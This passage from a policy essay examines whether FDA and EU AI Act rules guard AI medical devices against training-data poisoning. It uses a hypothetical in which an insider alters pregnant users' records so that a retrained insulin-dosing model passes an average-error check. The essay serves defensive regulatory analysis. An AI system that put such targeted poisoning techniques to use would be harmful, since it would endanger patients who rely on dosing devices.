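RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the final guidance added a section on version control. If investigators later suspect tampering, they need to know which release each patient was using. It would help them more if the manufacturer also recorded which training set produced each release.

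### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation already binds manufacturers. Niu and Lam explain that its Annex I requires that security attacks not cause devices to fail. The accompanying cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16, is non-binding and more general than the FDA's. The Regulation dates from 2017 and does not mention training data, but it puts closed-loop systems of this kind in class III, the highest-risk class, so a notified body examines the evidence before they are sold.

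The AI Act is more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or pre-trained components. Article 10 also requires data management practices that cover how data are collected, where they came from and how the developer cleaned and labelled them. In *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (2024), Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen expected the Act to reduce the risk to patients by putting AI security into law instead of leaving it to guidance.

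The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, the whole Act would have applied by August 2027. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design.

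The European Commission could also reduce the duties themselves. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because device law already gives equivalent protection. The articles it may limit include 10 and 15. It can't lower the overall level of protection, but it might decide that the general security duty in the Medical Device Regulation is close enough to Article 15. That would be a mistake for data poisoning, because securing a pump doesn't protect the records used to train its controller.

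A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Manufacturers therefore know when the poisoning rule should start to apply to them, but not exactly what it will require by then.

### An insulin algorithm retrained every year

Suppose a company sells an insulin-dosing algorithm for a pump and retrains it each January on the readings, doses and meals that users uploaded the previous year. In November, someone with access to the company's database alters the records of pregnant users, who make up 2% of all users.

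**In the United States**, the company has a 510(k) clearance and an authorised change control plan. The plan allows a new release if its average error in predicting glucose is no more than 1 mg/dL worse than that of the old one. After retraining, the error is 40 mg/dL worse for pregnant users and unchanged for everyone else. The average rises by

$$0.02 \times 40 = 0.8 \text{ mg/dL},$$

so the model passes. The company ships it, and the FDA doesn't review the release.

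A separate limit for pregnant users would have stopped the release, as long as the test records were genuine. If the company took its test records from the same altered uploads, the model's wrong predictions would match the false values. The FDA's draft guidance addresses part of this problem by recommending separate test data and an analysis of important subgroups. But unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, it needs to include only a reasonable number of patients from that subgroup. If the test set included three pregnant patients, a large error in their results might be mistaken for chance.

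Without a change control plan, the company would have to decide whether retraining was a big enough change to need a new 510(k). If it submitted one, FDA reviewers would see the new test results before release, but they would still mostly be reading the company's own description of its training data. The draft does not ask for a copy of the training set that reviewers could compare with readings stored on users' devices.

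In the European Union, the retrained algorithm would probably need a notified body's approval every year, since a new dosing model could affect safety. This outside review of each release would be an advantage over the US route. Until the AI Act's rules apply, however, the notified body would have no specific duty to ask how the company protected the uploads.

If the company first sells the algorithm in July 2028, the old design is exempt, but retraining in January 2029 could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change. The company could argue that the design is the network's structure and training procedure, which haven't changed. A regulator could answer that the parameters determine the dose, and that retraining has changed all of them. The amended Act doesn't settle this. For a dosing algorithm, the regulator's reading seems better, because patients are affected by the doses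 rather than the network's structure. However, under that reading a company could keep its exemption by not retraining, even when better data were available.

If the first sale is in September 2028, Articles 10 and 15 apply from the start. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model frozen between yearly releases "continues to learn". If it does, the EU would have something close to a change control plan, with the same weakness, because new records arrive after the assessor has approved the procedure.

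The rules on suppliers also fit users poorly. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the manufacturer and a third party that supplies components or services, and its 2026 amendment added fines for breaching this duty. A labelling contractor could sign such an agreement, if labelled data count as a component or service. A patient who sometimes enters carbohydrates they have not eaten is not a supplier in any useful sense, so the manufacturer would have to rely on checking the data.

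### Whether premarket review would catch poisoned data

Premarket review should catch a model that performs badly on most patients, provided the manufacturer tested it on clean data. It could also catch some targeted attacks, because the subgroup analysis that the FDA recommends for fairness is the right kind of test for them. A reviewer who asks where a pre-trained model came from might stop a company from using a doubtful one.

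There is some evidence that the testing is limited. Lunde searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, and many had small, uniform groups of patients and few subgroup analyses.

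The figure doesn't show that poisoned data could have slipped past the FDA in the other 97.5% of devices. Most authorised AI devices read images, and a manufacturer can test such a model quite well on stored scans whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed. If nobody has tampered with those scans, a large test set may expose a poisoned model better than a small trial would. Some manufacturers may also have run trials that Lunde's searches couldn't link to a device. The figure also covers all kinds of device, whereas automated insulin systems have gone through many trials.

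The 2.5% figure is therefore only modest evidence against premarket review, though it does show that defenders of the process can't assume each authorised device is supported by a trial. Lunde wasn't studying security, so the figure is not direct evidence about it.

Timing is a more serious problem than the number of trials. A trial tests only the version that exists when it takes place. Even an excellent trial by the company in the example in 2027 could not have detected a problem with records that someone altered in November 2028. A trial of any size would also have missed this fault if it had no pregnant participants.

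The FDA accepts in its draft that manufacturers may not be able to control every risk before release, because patients, diseases and data all change. It is writing about ordinary drift, but the argument applies at least as well to tampering. Premarket review protects well against a crude attack on the first release. But when a model learns from its users every year, most of the protection has to come from the company's own tests and from measures taken after release.

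### Manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers have objected to the draft on several grounds. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two major trade associations considered it at least partly redundant with existing FDA guidance. Their objection has some merit, since the cybersecurity section repeatedly refers readers to the 2023 document. But a company can follow general device security advice without considering who can edit its training set, so a few specific questions about data seem worth some repetition.

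The FDA had received 48 submissions by the time comments closed in April 2025, Medmarc reports. Some commenters asked whether the guidance should cover only advanced kinds of AI. For data poisoning, a better test would be how much the training records can change the treatment, because simple models are vulnerable too. Jagielski and colleagues corrupted the warfarin doses predicted by linear regression, one of the simplest methods, and many of the insulin systems that learn at all learn only a few numbers.

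A stronger objection is that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised this in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), its response to a later FDA discussion paper about generative AI devices. The Chamber supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An insulin controller would rank high on both. The FDA received more than 500 comments on that paper, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

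In trials, automated systems have given people with diabetes two to three more hours a day in the target range, and anyone who waits another year for one goes without that benefit. Avoiding such delays is a good reason not to demand a new clinical trial for every yearly update, but a much weaker reason to object to hashes, version records or a separate test set, which take little effort by comparison and would be wanted by a careful developer anyway.

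EU lawmakers have partly accepted the argument about the burden of compliance. In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, they wrote that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and they gave manufacturers more time. They kept medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules but moved machinery to a separate regime, which will have its own version of those rules.

### Monitoring after release

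Under the FDA's draft, a monitoring plan would cover changes in performance, shifts in the patient population and corrupted input data, such as missing values or duplicate records. These examples of corruption are all accidental. A check for duplicates wouldn't detect that someone had changed a reading of 62 to 110, though performance monitoring might show that patients did worse after the next release.

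EU device law already requires monitoring, and the AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on that plan, with an optional template for manufacturers.

In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals, so for now this is only a plan to design a monitoring scheme. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI products, and some have started to arrive.

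Pooling reports from many hospitals could reveal faults that no single hospital would recognise. Suppose a tampered update causes a device to give dangerous doses to one patient in 1,000. About 82% of hospitals with 200 patients on the device would have no cases, and most of the others would have one. A hundred such hospitals would have about 20 cases between them, and if these began soon after the update, somebody might investigate it.

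The scheme seems best suited to hospital equipment, including devices that learn from shared sensors. Most people with insulin pumps use them at home, without hospital monitoring, and the manufacturer holds most of the data. A home user who reports low glucose may also not know that the algorithm changed last week.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to override a device, suspend it across a unit and bring it back into use. When an algorithm runs on thousands of home pumps, only the manufacturer can do most of this quickly. Stopping the algorithm everywhere would suddenly return users to manual dosing. The manufacturer could restore the previous release instead, but that works only if the tampering began after it trained that release, and it may not know this when it has to decide.
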